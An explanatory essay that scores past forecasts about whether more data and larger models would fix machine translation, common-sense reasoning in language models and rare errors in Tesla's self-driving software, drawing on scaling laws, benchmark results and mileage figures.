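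The slogan can't be scored as a forecast because it gives no date or quantity. Church and Mercer, two of its early champions, were also fairly careful about translation. They acknowledged that the statistical method might fail there for reasons the linguist Noam Chomsky and others had given in the 1950s.

### A thousand times more text

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill made the best-known measurement of what more text could do. They wanted to build a better grammar checker and considered developing new algorithms, designing cleverer features, or giving an existing method more data, and they tried more data first.

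Experimenters replaced words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle", with a marker, and the program had to choose the word that belonged there. Nobody had to label the correct answers, because any well-edited text already contains them. Most researchers at the time trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text.

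They compared four learning methods: winnow, the perceptron, naive Bayes and a memory-based learner. The first three used the words and parts of speech around the gap. The memory-based learner was much simpler. It used only the word before and the word after, and chose whatever had most often appeared between them.

Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy kept rising all the way to a billion words. The curves were roughly log-linear, which means that accuracy followed

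accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(number of words),

so each doubling of the text added about the same amount, b. The table gives the figures they published for two of the pairs.

| Training text | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 100 million words labelled by the program | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million words labelled by the program | 95.9% | 82.5% |
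| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

A thousandfold increase in text is about ten doublings. On average, each doubling raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points for "among" and "between" and 0.25 for "then" and "than". Overall, the increase removed almost half of the errors on the first pair, which was harder, and about two-thirds on the second. This is a large improvement without new ideas, but a constant gain per doubling means that each further gain requires as much new text as all the text already used.

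The middle rows show that more data helped reliably only when the labels were correct. To avoid paying people to label data, Banko and Brill had ten versions of a program label new text and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy rose at first, then fell. When they kept every label, including the doubtful ones, accuracy at telling "among" from "between" dropped to 53%, little better than chance.

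Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows that a learning curve can seem to have flattened when more data would still help. When they trained a program on portions of a standard million-word collection, the results suggested that more text would help little. The billion-word experiment showed that this was wrong. It also changed the ranking of the methods, since the memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion.

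In the same paper, Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that the program had never seen in training, so more text might have fixed them. In another 42%, the nearby words did not show which word was correct, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", and they wrote that more data would not help. Most of the rest were mistakes in the newspaper.

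They concluded from the curves that researchers should put more effort into building large labelled collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. They estimated that checking the grammatical labels on a billion words by hand would cost $15 million, and suggested ways to reduce the cost. They did not predict that more text would solve language processing, and their own count of errors gave a reason to doubt that it would.

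### Google's translation forecasts

Franz Och, who led Google's translation team, came closer than anyone to a numerical forecast. In his slides for a September 2005 tutorial, *Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2005), he asked how much data a language model needs and answered "MORE".

He measured progress in BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100% for how closely a program's output matches several human translations. If p₁ to p₄ are the fractions of the program's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the human versions, then

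BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where B is a penalty for translations that are too short. The best research system for translating Arabic news scored 51% on the 2005 test of the US standards agency NIST, while some commercial systems scored between 10% and 34%. Och put human translators at about 63%.

Google's team had trained Arabic–English systems with language models built from increasing amounts of news text, doubling from 75 million words up to 18 billion. Each doubling added about half a point to the test score, while doubling the parallel text added about 2.5 points. Och considered a difference of about one point reliable on a typical test, so the evidence came from the steady rise over eight doublings rather than from any single step.

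He then extrapolated, expecting the score to rise from 53% to 59% with four times as much parallel text (600 million words) and four times as much relevant English text (150 billion words). On his slide, he credited three points of the gain to each. But quadrupling is two doublings, so at his own rates the parallel text would add five points and the English text one, for the same total. At those rates, matching the human score with more parallel text alone would have taken four doublings, to about 2.4 billion words of translated Arabic.

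Och did not say when Google would have the data. He also warned that BLEU could not rank translations of human quality, because on some tests machine translations had beaten the estimated human score and still read worse than human ones. When Google put its Arabic system online, Och (2006) told users in *Statistical machine translation live* that it worked better on news than on novels and that they should probably not try poetry. He promised better translations on average but did not claim that surprising mistakes would disappear.

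He was still enthusiastic in Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), where he said, "The magic comes from these massive amounts of data." But some languages had far more text than others. *Overview of Statistical MT* (2006), a tutorial, put parallel text with English at about 200 million words for languages such as Chinese and Arabic, about 30 million for various Western European languages, and far less for Bengali and Uzbek.

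### When is there enough text?

Three other Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the fullest argument for data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* in March 2009. They told their colleagues to stop looking for elegant theories of language. They noted that the greatest successes, speech recognition and translation, were harder than many tasks on which researchers had made less progress. These two had advanced further because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, leaving huge numbers of worked examples. Tasks without such a supply depended on expert labelling, which was slow and expensive. Encoding formal knowledge cost even more, and one project had spent $10,000 a page to encode a chemistry textbook.

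They also defended memorisation. Translation systems of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of phrases and their translations, and used general rules only where those worked better, as with dates. They wrote that in many cases a threshold of sufficient data seemed to exist. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did badly with thousands of pictures but quite well with millions. They thought that for many tasks, "once we have a billion or so examples", the examples approximately cover what is needed.

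The idea that examples could cover every case is the closest the champions of data came in their writing to a claim about brittleness, because a program with such examples would never meet a new case. Google's own figures suggest that language was a long way from that point. Och's largest language model, trained on about 219 billion words, held 45.6 billion different five-word sequences, two-thirds of which had occurred only once. The Good–Turing method, a standard estimate, divides the number of sequences seen once by the total counted to get the chance that the next sequence will be new. That is about 30 billion divided by 219 billion, or one in seven. The model could fall back on shorter sequences, so it did not fail that often, but new sequences would have been far rarer if the set of examples had been nearly complete.

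Halevy and colleagues still called the interpretation of text an open scientific problem. For example, "HP" in a table of companies might mean Hewlett-Packard or the drilling company Helmerich & Payne, and hundreds of businesses are called Joe's Pizza. They hoped that data would help here too, since a program could compare millions of web tables to find which column headings mean the same thing. Some readers were unconvinced. The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009) lists one reply titled "Strings are not Meanings" and another that was openly hostile.

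### Church's doubts

Kenneth Church, who had written the 1993 article with Mercer, was a more sympathetic critic. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he argued that his generation had succeeded by picking "low hanging fruit", the facts about language that fit into a few neighbouring words. In "The man who said that … is arriving today", the verb has to agree with "man" however long the middle part is. An n-gram model that covers five words at a time can't connect the two when they are further apart than that. More text improves the model's estimates for short sequences but doesn't increase the number of words it covers at once.

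Church conceded that nobody had yet done better. Attempts to handle unusual links between distant words had broken more sentences than they fixed. But he expected the easy gains to run out, and he noticed that the field had swung between data and theory every twenty years or so. His chart of these swings labeled the 2010s "A Return to Rationalism?", meaning the theory-led approach of Chomsky and Minsky. He also expected translation research to use increasingly rich linguistic representations.

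The closest thing to a reply came at the 2013 event where Brown and Mercer spoke, and it was mostly agreement. Philip Resnik, a linguist and former intern in the IBM group, said it was depressing to work on an idea for a year and then gain more by doubling the language model's data. Brown thought five-word sequences were the wrong way to handle grammatical agreement and that a program should instead find the noun. Another researcher, Bob Moore, argued that the growth of data had looked exponential but had already levelled off for the major languages, so the field would have to return to improving its models. He added that there would never be as much Swahili–English text as there already was French–English text.

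### Data or neural networks?

The better models arrived within three years, and they came from neural networks rather than grammar or larger phrase tables. In 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural network that reads a whole sentence before translating it. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that the network made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system when people compared translations of simple, isolated sentences. Google had been collecting translated text for more than a decade without an improvement of that size, so the new kind of model accounts for much of the gain.

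*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared phrase-based and neural systems trained to translate English into Spanish on equal amounts of parallel text, from 0.4 million to 386 million words. As the text doubled ten times, the phrase-based system's score rose from about 16 BLEU points to just over 28, or 1.2 points per doubling. The neural system started at under 2 points, because with so little text it produced fluent sentences that had little to do with the original. It overtook the phrase-based system at around 15 million words and finished at about 31 points.

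Switching from a phrase-based system to the neural network helped slightly more than doubling the phrase-based system's data twice when training data was most plentiful, but it made results worse when data was scarcest. The large improvement in 2016 required both the new model and the text that the champions of data had spent years collecting. The new model also dealt with part of the problem that Banko and Brill had thought more data would not fix, because it processes the whole sentence and can use clues outside a narrow window.

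Few of the statements from this period can be scored, because most of them were advice or enthusiasm.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Och in 2005: more text would keep improving translation | No date | Phrase-based systems were still gaining at 386 million words of parallel text in 2017 | Met |
| Och in 2005: a score of 59% with four times the data | No date | Later scores came from other tests and other mixtures of data | Too vague to score |
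| Halevy and colleagues in 2009: a billion or so examples are enough for "many tasks" | No date | They did not say which tasks | Too vague to score |
| Church in 2011: a return to rationalism | 2010s | Neural networks took over, with less explicit linguistics than before | Missed |
| Church in 2011: the next generation would probably improve on n-grams | No date | Neural language models replaced them | Met |
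| Moore in 2013: never as much Swahili–English text as French–English already had | Never | Nothing has contradicted it | Not yet due |

Church put a question mark after his forecast of a return to rationalism, so rating it "missed" is a little harsh. He correctly predicted that n-grams would reach their limits but was wrong about what would replace them. Nobody in the table forecast general robustness, with or without a date.

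### Translation in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models now do much of the translation that once needed dedicated systems. For widely used languages, ordinary test texts have become so easy that they no longer separate the best systems. The 2025 findings of the field's main annual competition carry the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Ambiguity that a whole paragraph resolves is much less of an obstacle than it was for a program that could look at only five words at a time. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used a sentence with this kind of ambiguity to argue that machines could not translate well without knowledge of the world.

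Rare languages have gained too, because a neural model can apply some of what it learns from one language to another. In 2024 Google used a large language model to add 110 languages to its translation service at once. But the shortage Moore described remains. Aycock and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, studied Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Earlier work had found that a language model could translate Kalamang when given a grammar book. Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples, which were parallel text.

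## Did larger neural networks acquire common sense as predicted?

Google's neural translator learned from sentences that people had already translated, but language models need only ordinary text, which is far more plentiful. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and everyday facts help with that. A model that has learned that glass breaks can better predict what follows "She dropped the tumbler". This gave researchers a new reason to expect models to acquire common sense, without anyone having to type it in or label examples.

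### The forecasts

In May 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google, expected computers to have common sense within a decade. Hinton was working on "thought vectors", lists of numbers meant to represent the meaning of whole sentences so that a program could reason with them. His forecast set a deadline of May 2025 but did not specify how to test whether a computer had common sense.

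In a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, excerpted on downes.ca, Hinton also called for "a massive increase in scale", meaning both bigger networks and more data. He compared the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain with the 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, in OpenAI's new language model GPT-3. But he did not think size would be enough. He expected deep learning to do everything after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*. His example was the transformer, the 2017 network design that GPT-3 uses.

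The writer Gwern Branwen made bolder claims in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 appeared. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" was that once researchers have a network design that can grow, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Branwen wrote that problems with simple networks "vanish" when the network, data and computation are all very large. The essay's claim that training on more and harder tasks produces "ever more human-like performance, generalization, and robustness" is close to a claim of general robustness.

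The essay makes one numerical forecast about common sense. "Eyeballing the graphs", Branwen expected models to beat WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, by the time they had ten trillion parameters. Branwen also asked what larger models would learn, answered "I don't know", and added that nobody else seemed to know either. The essay quotes Hinton's joking extrapolation from GPT-3, that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 4.398 trillion parameters, which is two to the power of 42.

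Two optimistic statements from 2022 differed in how precise they were. According to B&T's *The Robo-Pocalypse Is Upon Us!* (2022), Nando de Freitas of Google's DeepMind laboratory said of the challenges on the way to human-level AI that "the game is over!", which can't be scored. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought it 66% likely that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that makes "few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems", and suggested beating a ten-year-old child as a possible standard. He had already tested a five-year-old on questions that Gary Marcus had used to show GPT-3's weaknesses. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%.

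### What a scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in size came from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of very different sizes on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. For a large model held back only by a shortage of data, they found that

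L(D) = (D_c / D)^α_D.

Here D is the number of tokens in the training data, and L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. D_c and α_D are constants. D_c is about 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and depends on details such as how the text is divided into tokens. The exponent α_D, about 0.095, determines how fast the loss falls as data grows.

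With 23 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.09, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in eight for the correct token. To halve the loss, the data must grow by a factor r such that

r^0.095 = 2, so r = 2^(1/0.095) ≈ 1,475.

That means about 34 trillion tokens, far beyond the range of the experiments. The typical probability would then be a little over one in three. Each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about 6%. Banko and Brill's grammar programs had also improved steadily with each doubling of their text, but Kaplan and colleagues showed the pattern for a general measure of prediction and could use it to plan much larger models.

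Researchers can now partly explain the exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates it from how quickly the statistical links between tokens weaken with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding passage gets longer. The predictions closely matched training runs on two collections of text.

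The formula forecasts average prediction error. Neither it nor this explanation of it covers any specific ability, so forecasting whether a model will understand freezers requires a further argument. Kaplan and colleagues did find that as models improved on the kind of web text they were trained on, they improved about equally on books and Wikipedia, although their error on those sources stayed higher by a constant amount. This is encouraging evidence that the gains carry over to other sources, but it is still an average over large amounts of mostly ordinary writing.

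### From better prediction to common sense

*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that a network first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together. Once it has learned these easy patterns, its remaining errors are in places where prediction requires knowledge of the world. One of Branwen's examples is a model that predicts ice cream put in a freezer will "melt". People can predict English text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen argues that a model that did as well would have to understand what people understand.

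This argument is strong for a perfect predictor but weaker for any model that someone can actually train, because common sense mistakes barely affect the average loss. In one of Branwen's examples, a model has to choose between "he" and "she" for a person called Janelle. Always choosing correctly instead of guessing lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. For mistakes such as describing a dead character as alive, Branwen put the effect at less than ten-thousandths of a bit. A model could therefore reduce its loss for a long time by learning more names and dates while still making absurd mistakes. Branwen listed this danger among the reasons for doubt.

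It is also hard to predict how much ability a given fall in loss will bring. Branwen calculated that GPT-3 had about half the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2, but the calculation appears to compare a figure in bits with one in natural-logarithm units. In a common unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. If so, a fairly small improvement in prediction accompanied a large improvement in ability that nobody could have forecast from the loss curve.

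Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In OpenAI's tests, accuracy at arithmetic jumped between the second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

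If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers will therefore show a leap even though the underlying skill improved gradually. This explains much of the apparent leap, but scoring whole answers still matters because people doing arithmetic need every digit to be right.

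A comment in the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* suggests that if thousands of separate abilities each improve in a burst at a different model size, the average loss will still fall smoothly. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, describe another way loss can improve without a matching change in behaviour. Loss depends on the probability of the correct token, but a model that always outputs its most probable token is right only if the correct token ranks first. The correct token's probability can rise for a long time before its rank changes.

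Both sides of the dispute agreed that the loss fell smoothly, but neither could use it to predict when models would acquire common sense. Because the scaling laws did not directly give benchmark scores, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the scores of GPT-3's eight versions to project those of larger models. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report that performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. They trained a network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from a model's earlier results, and its average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. Forecasts of scores on known tests have become fairly good, but an ability can be forecast this way only if there is a test for it.

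### Cheese in the fridge

OpenAI's researchers were more cautious about GPT-3 than some of its admirers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they wrote that it seemed to have special difficulty with "common sense physics", particularly questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" They had noticed this informally and gave no error rate.

GPT-3 held the record on PIQA, a test of this kind of knowledge. It scored 81.0% with no worked examples and 82.8% with several, ahead of the previous best of 79.4%. These scores may be partly due to test questions leaking into the training data. The researchers found that 29% of the questions overlapped with GPT-3's training text, and the model scored three points lower on the rest. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, showed a similar drop, so they suspected that the overlapping questions were just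 easier. They also noted that PIQA scores rose rather slowly with model size.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, predicted that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". It argued that this kind of training treats every token as equally important, and that a model trained only on text lacks a great deal of context about the physical world. It said another approach would probably be needed as well, and suggested learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or adding images.

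### PIQA and HellaSwag, from release to near-saturation

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) was designed to test physical knowledge that text tends to leave out, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. Crowd workers browsed a do-it-yourself website for ideas, then wrote a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that does not. For making an outdoor pillow, the working solution is to blow into a bin bag and tie it with a rubber band, while the other uses a tin can instead of the bag. Choosing between the two solutions at random gives 50% accuracy.

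RoBERTa, the best model at the time, got 90% of the questions right when the two solutions differed by the word "spoon", and 75% when they differed by "water", which has many more uses. It did about as well as chance when the difference was "before" or "after", or "top" or "bottom".

In the *HellaSwag* benchmark, a model must choose the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the passages from video captions and how-to articles, kept each real continuation, and used an early language model to write the wrong ones. They then repeatedly trained a second model to spot the machine-written endings and replaced those it spotted. The wrong endings that remained were hard for models to rule out but still obviously silly to people.

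| When | System | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Best model at release | 77.1% | 47.3% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, given a few examples | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, trained further on common sense questions | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | not reported | 95.3% |
| | People | 94.9% | 95.6% |

Models thus went from answering under half of HellaSwag's questions correctly to human-level accuracy in less than four years. This took far less computation than Zellers and colleagues had feared. They plotted accuracy against training time and estimated that reaching human level would take a billion hours on a single graphics chip, or more than 100,000 years, "unless algorithmic improvements are made". Algorithms did improve, so the estimate was not a failed forecast, but it shows how misleading it can be to project how much computation a task will need while methods are still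 changing.

### What the scores measure

Zellers and colleagues had built HellaSwag because models could score well on its predecessor, SWAG, by exploiting flaws in the test. Google's BERT model scored 86.7% on SWAG, and still scored 74.8% when the researchers removed the passage and left only the endings. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. The researchers warned that later models might also beat HellaSwag by "picking up on spurious patterns".

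Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found, in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, that about 68% of models' answers to HellaSwag questions stayed the same when the passage was deleted or replaced with dummy Latin. They also had a language model check all 10,042 questions in the public test set, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. The model found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions, such as one in which a car seat will look better "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It found more than one acceptable ending in 8% of the questions.

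Their figures also give a rough idea of how much size helps. They tested two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. With the passage, the larger model scored 84% and the smaller 66%, a difference of 18 points. Without it, the models scored 62% and 48%, a difference of 14 points. Most of the larger model's advantage therefore remained when there was no situation to reason about.

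The scores are still informative. Rejecting an absurd sentence takes some knowledge of the world, and a person could rule out the vinyl seats without reading the passage. The passage also helped the larger Qwen model. When the researchers showed it all four endings at once and asked for the best, it scored 92% with the passage and 70% without it. A score of 92% is therefore good evidence that a model can tell sensible text from nonsense, but weaker evidence that it can work out what happens next.

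Bisk and colleagues had expected that models might one day match people on PIQA through heavy training on similar material, but they wrote that this was "very much *not the point*", because they believed physical knowledge should come from interacting with the world. UNICORN came close to human scores in much the way they described. The later results count against them if they meant that text cannot teach a model how objects behave, but they were right if they meant that a high score on PIQA would not guarantee reliable physical knowledge elsewhere.

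*Global PIQA* (2025) tests whether models' common sense holds up across languages. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote everyday questions for it and translated one set into 131 language varieties. The leading models did well overall, but accuracy on the translated questions differed by as much as 68 percentage points between languages. A bilingual person keeps the same knowledge of everyday objects when switching languages. The models may have had trouble with the language rather than the physics, but the user gets a wrong answer either way.

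### Scoring the forecasts

Hinton's 2015 forecast is too vague to score, though it was closer than most people would have guessed at the time. On one reasonable reading it came true, because by May 2025 language models could answer most of the everyday questions an ordinary user was likely to type, which no program could do in 2015. But the best models still did worse than ordinary people on SimpleBench, a test of everyday trick questions, so the forecast missed if common sense means not making mistakes that any adult would avoid, which is also a reasonable reading.

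| Forecast | Due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton in 2015: common sense within a decade | May 2025 | Good answers to most everyday questions, with lapses no adult would make | Too vague to score |
| Branwen in 2020: better predictors would stop making errors like melting ice cream in a freezer | No date | Current models answer such questions correctly | Met |
| Branwen in 2020: WinoGrande would fall by ten trillion parameters | No date | Branwen set no passing score, and the leading laboratories stopped publishing model sizes | Too vague to score |
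| Branwen in 2020: ever more human-like robustness | No date | Branwen proposed no measure | Too vague to score |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 team in 2020: pure prediction would probably hit limits | No date | Laboratories added other methods, so nobody found out | Too vague to score |
| Branwen in 2022: researchers would confirm that the largest vision models resist adversarial images | 2024 | No confirmation by 2025 | Missed |
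| Alexander in 2022: few or no embarrassing errors (66% likely) | Before 2030 | | Not yet due |

The 2022 forecast about adversarial images comes from *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, in which Branwen looked two years ahead. Adversarial images are pictures altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misidentify them. This was the most specific of the forecasts about robustness. In 2025 Branwen marked it "not yet proven" and added that researchers had largely abandoned the subject as they turned to smaller models. The lack of confirmation counts against the forecast, even if the claim could be called untested, because Branwen had predicted that confirmation would come.

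### How much credit should scale get?

The "met" for Branwen's freezer example means that the mistake went away, not that scale removed it, because laboratories changed several other things between 2020 and 2026. They trained models on instructions and on people's judgements of good and bad answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, and trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They also gave models tools for looking things up and running calculations. Most of these additions resemble what the GPT-3 team suggested when it expected prediction alone to fall short.

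UNICORN beat GPT-3 by 7 points on PIQA and almost 15 on HellaSwag with less than a tenth of the parameters, because it had been trained on the right kind of questions. Model size became harder to define. In 2022 Branwen predicted that parameter counts would stop growing, because newer scaling laws had shown that the largest models had been trained on too little text for their size.

When Marcus offered Alexander a bet that GPT-4 would still make many reasoning errors, he specified a model with "basically the same architecture but with more data". That condition would have isolated the effect of scale. Alexander declined because he also expected errors. A proper test would put everyday questions that none of the builders had seen to both a very large model trained only to predict text and smaller models that had received all the other training. Public releases don't provide that comparison,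 because size and methods changed together.

Defenders of scaling reply that the additions are forms of scaling too. Reinforcement learning applies more computation to more problems, long reasoning applies more computation to each answer, and human judgements are more data. Defenders can also point to the original 2020 essay, in which Branwen imagined a model a hundred times larger, trained on video and other material as well as text, with supervised training and reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. In 2025 Branwen added that this had "roughly" happened.

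A second reply is that the additions mostly bring out what a model has already learned from text. Branwen wrote in a 2022 essay that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If a model fails a question asked one way but passes when told to work through it step by step, it already had the relevant knowledge. Experiments that year partly supported this, because step-by-step prompts helped large models a great deal and small ones very little.

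These replies make a good case that scale was necessary, but a much weaker one that it was sufficient. The first reply also risks making the hypothesis impossible to refute, because if worked solutions, rewards and search tools all count as scale, no improvement could come from anything else. Lenat and Feigenbaum protected their hypothesis in the same way when they counted the know-how for using facts as more knowledge. In the scaling laws, scale has a narrower meaning: a model, its data or its computation grows while the task of predicting text stays the same. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit that meaning because it changes the task.

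Alexander gave a 66% chance that a model with few embarrassing errors would exist by 2030, but only a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without another paradigm shift. He did not count additions such as sensors and longer inputs as a shift, and he did not say whether using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason would count as one.

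## Did more driving data and better language models remove rare errors on schedule?

Forecasts about common sense are hard to score partly because common sense has no unit of measurement. With driving, carmakers can count the miles their software learns from, and Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has said more than once how many miles self-driving would require. The heads of chatbot companies had no similar measure, but in 2023 two of them gave dates by which their models would mostly stop making things up.

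### Six billion miles, then ten

In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) expected worldwide approval of self-driving cars to require "something on the order of 6 billion miles" of driving. Tesla's fleet was adding just over 3 million miles a day at the time. He predicted that the company would learn from this driving until its software was ten times safer than a human driver, and that owners could then summon a car from almost anywhere and sleep during the trip.

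Musk gave no date, but at 3 million miles a day, 6 billion miles would have taken 2,000 days, until January 2022, or less time as Tesla sold more cars. He wrote that even once the software was far better than the average driver, regulators would take a good while to approve it, and some would take much longer than others.

In January 2026 Musk gave a higher figure, writing in an X post quoted by CarScoops that safe driving without supervision needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". He blamed reality's "super long tail of complexity", according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) calls this a moved goalpost. That may be right, but the two figures measure slightly different things. In 2016 Musk was estimating how many miles regulators would want to see, and in 2026 how many the software would need to learn from.

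### Why count miles?

A large fleet records plenty of ordinary driving within weeks. What remains is a huge variety of situations that each come up very seldom, such as a mattress sliding off a van or a police officer waving cars through a red light. If a situation arises on average once in N miles, a fleet that has driven M miles will have met it about M/N times, and the chance that it has never met it is

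e^(−M/N).

A fleet that has driven 6 billion miles will have met a one-in-100-million-mile situation about 60 times. It has a 55% chance of never having met a given one-in-10-billion-mile situation, and driving on to 10 billion miles lowers that chance only to 37%. Each situation this rare matters little by itself, but there may be a great many of them.

Miles also count as evidence of safety. In his plan, Musk cited a rate of one death for every 89 million miles on American roads. Over 6 billion miles, that rate gives about 67 deaths, while a system ten times safer would have about seven, a difference that is easy to see. Over 89 million miles, the expected deaths would be one and a tenth of one, and a regulator could learn almost nothing from comparing them.

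Miles driven under human supervision can supply training examples of rare events, because the car's cameras record a mattress in the road no matter who is steering. But those miles are poor evidence of what the car would do by itself, because the driver takes over when the car is about to make a mistake.

### What Tesla's cars could do

Tesla publishes a running total of miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and navigates while the driver watches the road. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that the total reached 7 billion on 27 December 2025 and 10 billion on 4 May 2026. The fleet was adding about 14 million miles a day at the start of 2026 and presumably fewer before that, so the total probably passed 6 billion by mid-October 2025.

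That is almost four years later than the pace of 2016 implied. But FSD did not exist in 2016, and Musk was counting miles driven with Autopilot, a simpler assistance system. If Autopilot miles count, the fleet may well have reached 6 billion on time. Teslarati noted that Tesla's Chinese branch has claimed 10 billion "Autopilot" miles without defining the term. Musk later repeated the 6 billion estimate during FSD's test programme, and Teslarati took him to mean FSD miles in *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*.

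By either count, Tesla did not win worldwide approval at 6 billion miles. In the autumn of 2025 its customers still had to supervise their cars, and according to Electrek the company then missed a promise to release an unsupervised version by the end of that year. Customers were still supervising when the total passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, and Musk had delayed the unsupervised customer version to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

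A few Tesla taxis were already running without a safety monitor inside. But *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had logged only 380,000 miles of such driving by late July. The company's cars had driven more than 26,000 supervised miles for every unsupervised one.

Progress after that was faster. By August the taxis in Austin appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*), and the unsupervised total had passed a million miles by 3 September. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" taxi miles but did not say whether that included supervised rides (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

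*特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, lists taxi services in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Musk said at the meeting that he hoped FSD would be approved across the European Union and in China that month. In January he had expected both approvals in February. He also said Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs, small cars with no steering wheel or pedals, by the end of the year. But according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), Tesla's staff still had to move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and the software that would let owners do it was unfinished.

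Tesla reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles driven with FSD switched on, compared with one for every 660,000 miles for the average American driver. That eightfold difference is not far from the tenfold goal of 2016, but the FSD figure measures the software and an attentive human together, and Tesla counts crashes differently from the national statistics. Its Austin taxis had 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles up to February 2026, which Electrek puts at roughly four times the human rate on similar streets. The real gap may be narrower, because 14 crashes is a small sample and people often don't report minor bumps.

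City streets are harder to drive than motorways, and they accounted for only about 3.7 billion of the first 10 billion miles. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, argues in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes with FSD grew faster than miles in 2026. Motorhead also reports that the share of miles driven off the motorway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, so some of the increase in crashes per mile may reflect harder driving rather than worse software.

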